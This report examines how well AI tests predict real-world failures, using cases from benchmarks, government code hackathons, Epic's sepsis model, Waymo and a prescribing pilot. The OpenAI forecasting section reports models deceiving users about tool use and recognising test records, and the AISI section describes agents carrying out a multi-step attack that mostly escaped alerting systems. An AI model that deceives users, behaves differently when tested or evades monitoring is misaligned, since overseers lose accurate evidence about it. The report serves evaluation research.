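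A structured safety argument, or safety case, combines several kinds of evidence to support a specific claim. For example, the bank might claim that the chatbot reveals confidential data in fewer than one in a million conversations because the model's draft replies contain such data in fewer than one in 10,000, and a separate filter misses fewer than one in 100 of those cases. Supporting the claim about the model takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting the claim about the filter takes about 300. Testing the whole system directly would take about three million.

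The multiplication is valid only if the testers try the filter on the kind of leak that the model produces. If they use obvious leaks written by staff, the filter may catch all 300 and then miss the subtle ones that get past the model. The bank could strengthen its argument by changing the design so that the chatbot can only read the logged-in customer's records. That would rule out many leaks in situations nobody tested, provided the access controls work.

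Such arguments about the model itself still rest largely on judgement. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### How far current tests are from these conditions

Many published benchmarks do not meet the basic conditions for these calculations. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences.

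| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Chose all items because they were easily available | 12.3% |
| Chose some items for that reason | A further 27.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

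The sampling figures matter most for predicting failures. A confidence interval describes a wider set of tasks only if the test items are a fair sample of those tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

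The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may be better or worse. One expert judged most of the papers alone, and agreement was only moderate on the sample that two experts read. Small differences between the percentages are therefore not meaningful, but so many papers lack statistical testing that disagreement between reviewers can't explain the result.

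Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between test results before release and performance in the real world. They attribute it to benchmarks that measure the wrong thing, scores that do not predict behaviour in use, and failures that nobody anticipated. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In another, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical conversations and found that models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

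Schwartz and colleagues argue that closing the gap requires evidence from people using AI in context, including how their habits change. They propose testing hubs that would combine red teaming with field tests, as the ARIA pilot did, but with hundreds or thousands of ordinary users over days or weeks. Their position paper does not test whether such hubs would predict harm better than benchmarks do.

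By the rule of three, if testers saw no failures among 5,000 users with one conversation each, they could rule out only failures more common than about one in 1,700 conversations. Field tests of this size are too small to measure rare failures directly. They could still show which situations come up and how often, and testers need those frequencies to reweight results from the hard cases.

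## Pilots in real operations and records of deployed systems

Real use provides those frequencies and the only direct check on a test's predictions. Few developers publish both a test result and a comparable figure from real use, so most comparisons between the two are incomplete.

### Searching government code for real flaws

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), describes a month of weekly hackathons in 2026 where staff from nine UK government organisations used leading AI models to search published government code for security flaws. GC3 is a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

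GC3 already knew from AISI's tests that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. It ran the hackathons because a high score in an artificial environment does not necessarily mean that a model will find real flaws, or that anyone will fix them. A government department's code differs from a range with planted flaws, such as The Last Ones, because nobody knows how many flaws the code has, and a safeguard elsewhere may already make a flaw harmless.

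Participants recorded 407 findings. Departments already knew about some of them and had other safeguards in place against those, although Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, counts them all as vulnerabilities. GC3 does not say how many were new. Departments fixed all the critical findings, and GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

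One serious flaw was in an automated process attached to the code of an important digital service. Anyone could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, which would start the process and make it run part of the comment as a program. An attacker could have used this to steal access credentials and approve further changes.

The models also raised false alarms, and they produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. One team passed each project through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line, determined whether the flaw was exposed and dealt with the remaining false alarms. Another team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to the models as leads.

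GC3 gives no false alarm rate, so the pilot can't show what share of the models' reports were right. It also can't show what share of the flaws the models missed, because nobody knows the total. In the next phase, GC3 could estimate the share missed by planting a few realistic flaws in private copies of the code and counting how many the teams find. Comparing their results with those of a team using only conventional tools would show how much the AI added.

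The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. If an engineer needed two hours per finding, checking all 407 would take about 20 working weeks.

### AISI's test on a copy of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise against the cloud platform its researchers use. The exercise used a staging copy, which has the same design and defences as the real platform but no real users or data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

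AISI staff tried three methods. The easiest to start was having a coding agent read the source code and list security problems. This produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than rated or could not be exploited in practice. Some were trade-offs that AISI had made deliberately. Sorting the reports required AISI's most experienced engineers, so this method took the most staff time overall.

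In the other two methods, an agent carried out an attack, either by itself or with a security researcher approving each action. Both methods found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. It took five steps, and one model found it for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

AISI's cyber ranges had given a fair indication of this ability, since models had already combined many steps into one attack there. They gave much less indication of the false alarms, because a wrong guess in a range uses up only the agent's time and tokens, while a defender has to pay somebody to investigate every wrong report. A test for defensive use should therefore score false alarms as well as successes.

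The staging copy also had working detection systems, which most of the ranges lacked. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. AISI does not report whether a security team would have responded in time to stop the attack.

### The Epic sepsis model

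Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-record software, released a model that continually scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

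In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert setting they examined, the model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

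*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outsiders. The first is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a patient's score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. The model would then look accurate without giving the doctor any warning. The second is that the developers compared the model's predictions with labels that were not based on clinical criteria. The third is that a model that works in some hospitals may not work in others.

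Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Doctors received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

| Version | Who measured it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
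| 1 | Epic, at three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| 1 | Outside researchers, pooled estimate | 0.65 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, at four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, at three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues, at four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Epic's figures predicted hospital results much better for the second version than for the first, although results still varied more between hospitals than Epic's range suggested. But a good AUROC does not guarantee useful alerts. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many or far too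 few alerts.

The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Using a model can also change the records used to judge it. The study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The overall sepsis rate did not change after the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small. The study was not designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives, which would require a comparison group.

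Many hospitals were slow to act on the evidence. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, probably have the best-documented record of any AI system used in public. Waymo describes its crash statistics as a check on past performance and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road.

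Some of the early evidence on the safety of driverless cars came from simulation. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises a study in which Waymo's software faced simulated crashes. The software avoided every crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

Waymo's results on the road are also good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) puts the difference at 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 expected from human drivers. With that many crashes,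 chance alone would move the 82% figure by only about three percentage points either way. The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a larger source of doubt.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure for a longer period. The check is only partly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies.

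The pattern of crashes matches the simulation quite well. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Good driving protects a car less when another driver fails to brake, a weakness the simulation had also shown.

Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers also varied between cities. It was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. A national average would therefore be a poor forecast for a new city. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that Waymo's frequent changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past driving.

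### Waymo's failures in construction zones

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of test driving on freeways. The crash record provided little evidence about how safe these trips would be. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from their study because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period, and an earlier version of Waymo's own safety page also limited its comparison to surface streets.

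*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases on three days in spring 2026 in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo found that its software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

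Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. By the end of June, every vehicle that could drive without a human had the new software, and some were back on freeways. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as explaining that cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after the corrective action that followed the May incidents.

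Waymo does not say in the recall filing whether its simulations had included such closures. It may not have simulated them, or the simulated ones may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The November failure is harder to excuse than the first because by then Waymo knew about the problem, had changed the software and had presumably tested the change.

The 82% figure could be correct and the regulator could still be right to act. According to Waymo, the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not appear in its crash statistics. A car that drives at speed past road workers creates a serious risk even if it hits no one.

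It is also hard to tell how often the cars fail in this way. In May, Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported the company's statement that its cars navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have driven through construction zones about 380,000 times between the first listed failure on 11 April and the last on 18 May, and 13 failures would be about one in 29,000. But if only 1% of those trips were on freeways, the failure rate there would be about one in 290. The failures were also clustered, with five on one day and seven on another, as you would expect when every car runs similar software.

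### Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the model's release, the same grader examined real conversations with it.

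This method largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When GPT-5.2 classified records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real conversations and a similar share of those from simulated ones.

When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI also covers with deliberately difficult prompts, predictions from those prompts were little better than chance, at 54% correct, compared with 92% for the simulation.

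Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

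A much simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a warning, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

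The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, but they made them with a method they had improved after the model's release. OpenAI therefore could not have used these exact forecasts to decide whether to release the model. The same grader produced both the predicted and the real rates. If it can't detect some form of deception, both rates will omit that deception, and the forecast will still look accurate.

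The real rate also changes while a model is in use. For a typical category, it varied more during that time than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' instructions after release. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. Jones and colleagues designed their extrapolation method for such failures, but they checked it against further test queries rather than live use.

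AI agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model invent the tools' responses in coding sessions taken from OpenAI's internal use. An AI judge, asked to pick the real session from a pair, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

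Outsiders can't usually obtain a company's private conversations, so the researchers also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outside auditor to tell a common failure from a rare one. However, the researchers could check only OpenAI's models, and old ChatGPT conversations may be less representative of how people use other companies' products.

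### Staged release as a test

A developer can also release a system in stages and treat each stage as a test for the next. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that human oversight decreases in three stages.

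| Patients | What a doctor does | What happens if the doctor finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | The patient never receives the treatment |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already have started it |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Most similar errors may go unnoticed |

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6%. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that it will affect none of the first 500. After that, the chance of finding it depends on how many prescriptions doctors check. If they check 20 of 500 a week, they have a 4% chance of seeing any particular one.

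These limits also assume that the doctor notices every error, but doctors may rely too heavily on the AI. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the doctor and the AI may both miss it. For some of the first 100 patients, a doctor could write a prescription before seeing the AI's choice. This would reveal disagreements that approval alone might hide and allow a comparison with ordinary care. Following up with patients later would show whether the treatment worked or caused side effects, which reviewing the prescription cannot establish.

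The early stages of a release are useful as a test only if someone has decided beforehand how many errors, and of what kind, would stop the release from advancing. The organisation also has to be able to return to the previous stage. Waymo could do this in November because it owns its cars and could take them off freeways while still running them on city streets.

### What incident reports leave out

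Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it is hard to calculate a failure rate from them. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues had to discard most of these reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers.

| Reports from July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1,692 |
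| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Usable reports of real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of those, crashes involving Waymo | 89 |
| Of those, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The raw total is more than ten times the number of crashes that can be compared with police records. The researchers had to read the crash descriptions and judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They expect this to become unworkable as the number of vehicles grows.

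Human drivers' records have the opposite problem, because people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injuries. Driverless-car companies report more completely because they risk penalties if they don't, so comparing the two sets of records directly would make driverless cars look worse than they are. Under-reporting may make chatbots look better than they are, since a user who believes false advice has no reason to complain.

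A change in reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. In June 2025, the US regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents, so the number of reports could fall even if the cars drove exactly as before.

The number of incidents also means little without knowing how much people used the system. Companies don't have to disclose how far their automated vehicles drive, and Waymo is the only one that publishes detailed figures. The data include 50 comparable crashes for Cruise, which has since closed its driverless taxi service, but without its mileage nobody can tell from them whether its cars were safer than Waymo's. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. If users report 40 harmful answers from one chatbot and ten from another, the first may be more dangerous, or it may just have more users or an easier way to complain.

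Even a reliable failure rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers in the same cities, but a company whose AI agent deletes one customer file in 10,000 may not know how often its own staff do the same. General lists of AI incidents may also mix ordinary use with events caused by tests, such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Recording the setting of each incident would solve that problem. The other problems require more information from developers, including how often people use a system for each kind of task and how often people doing the same work without it make similar mistakes.
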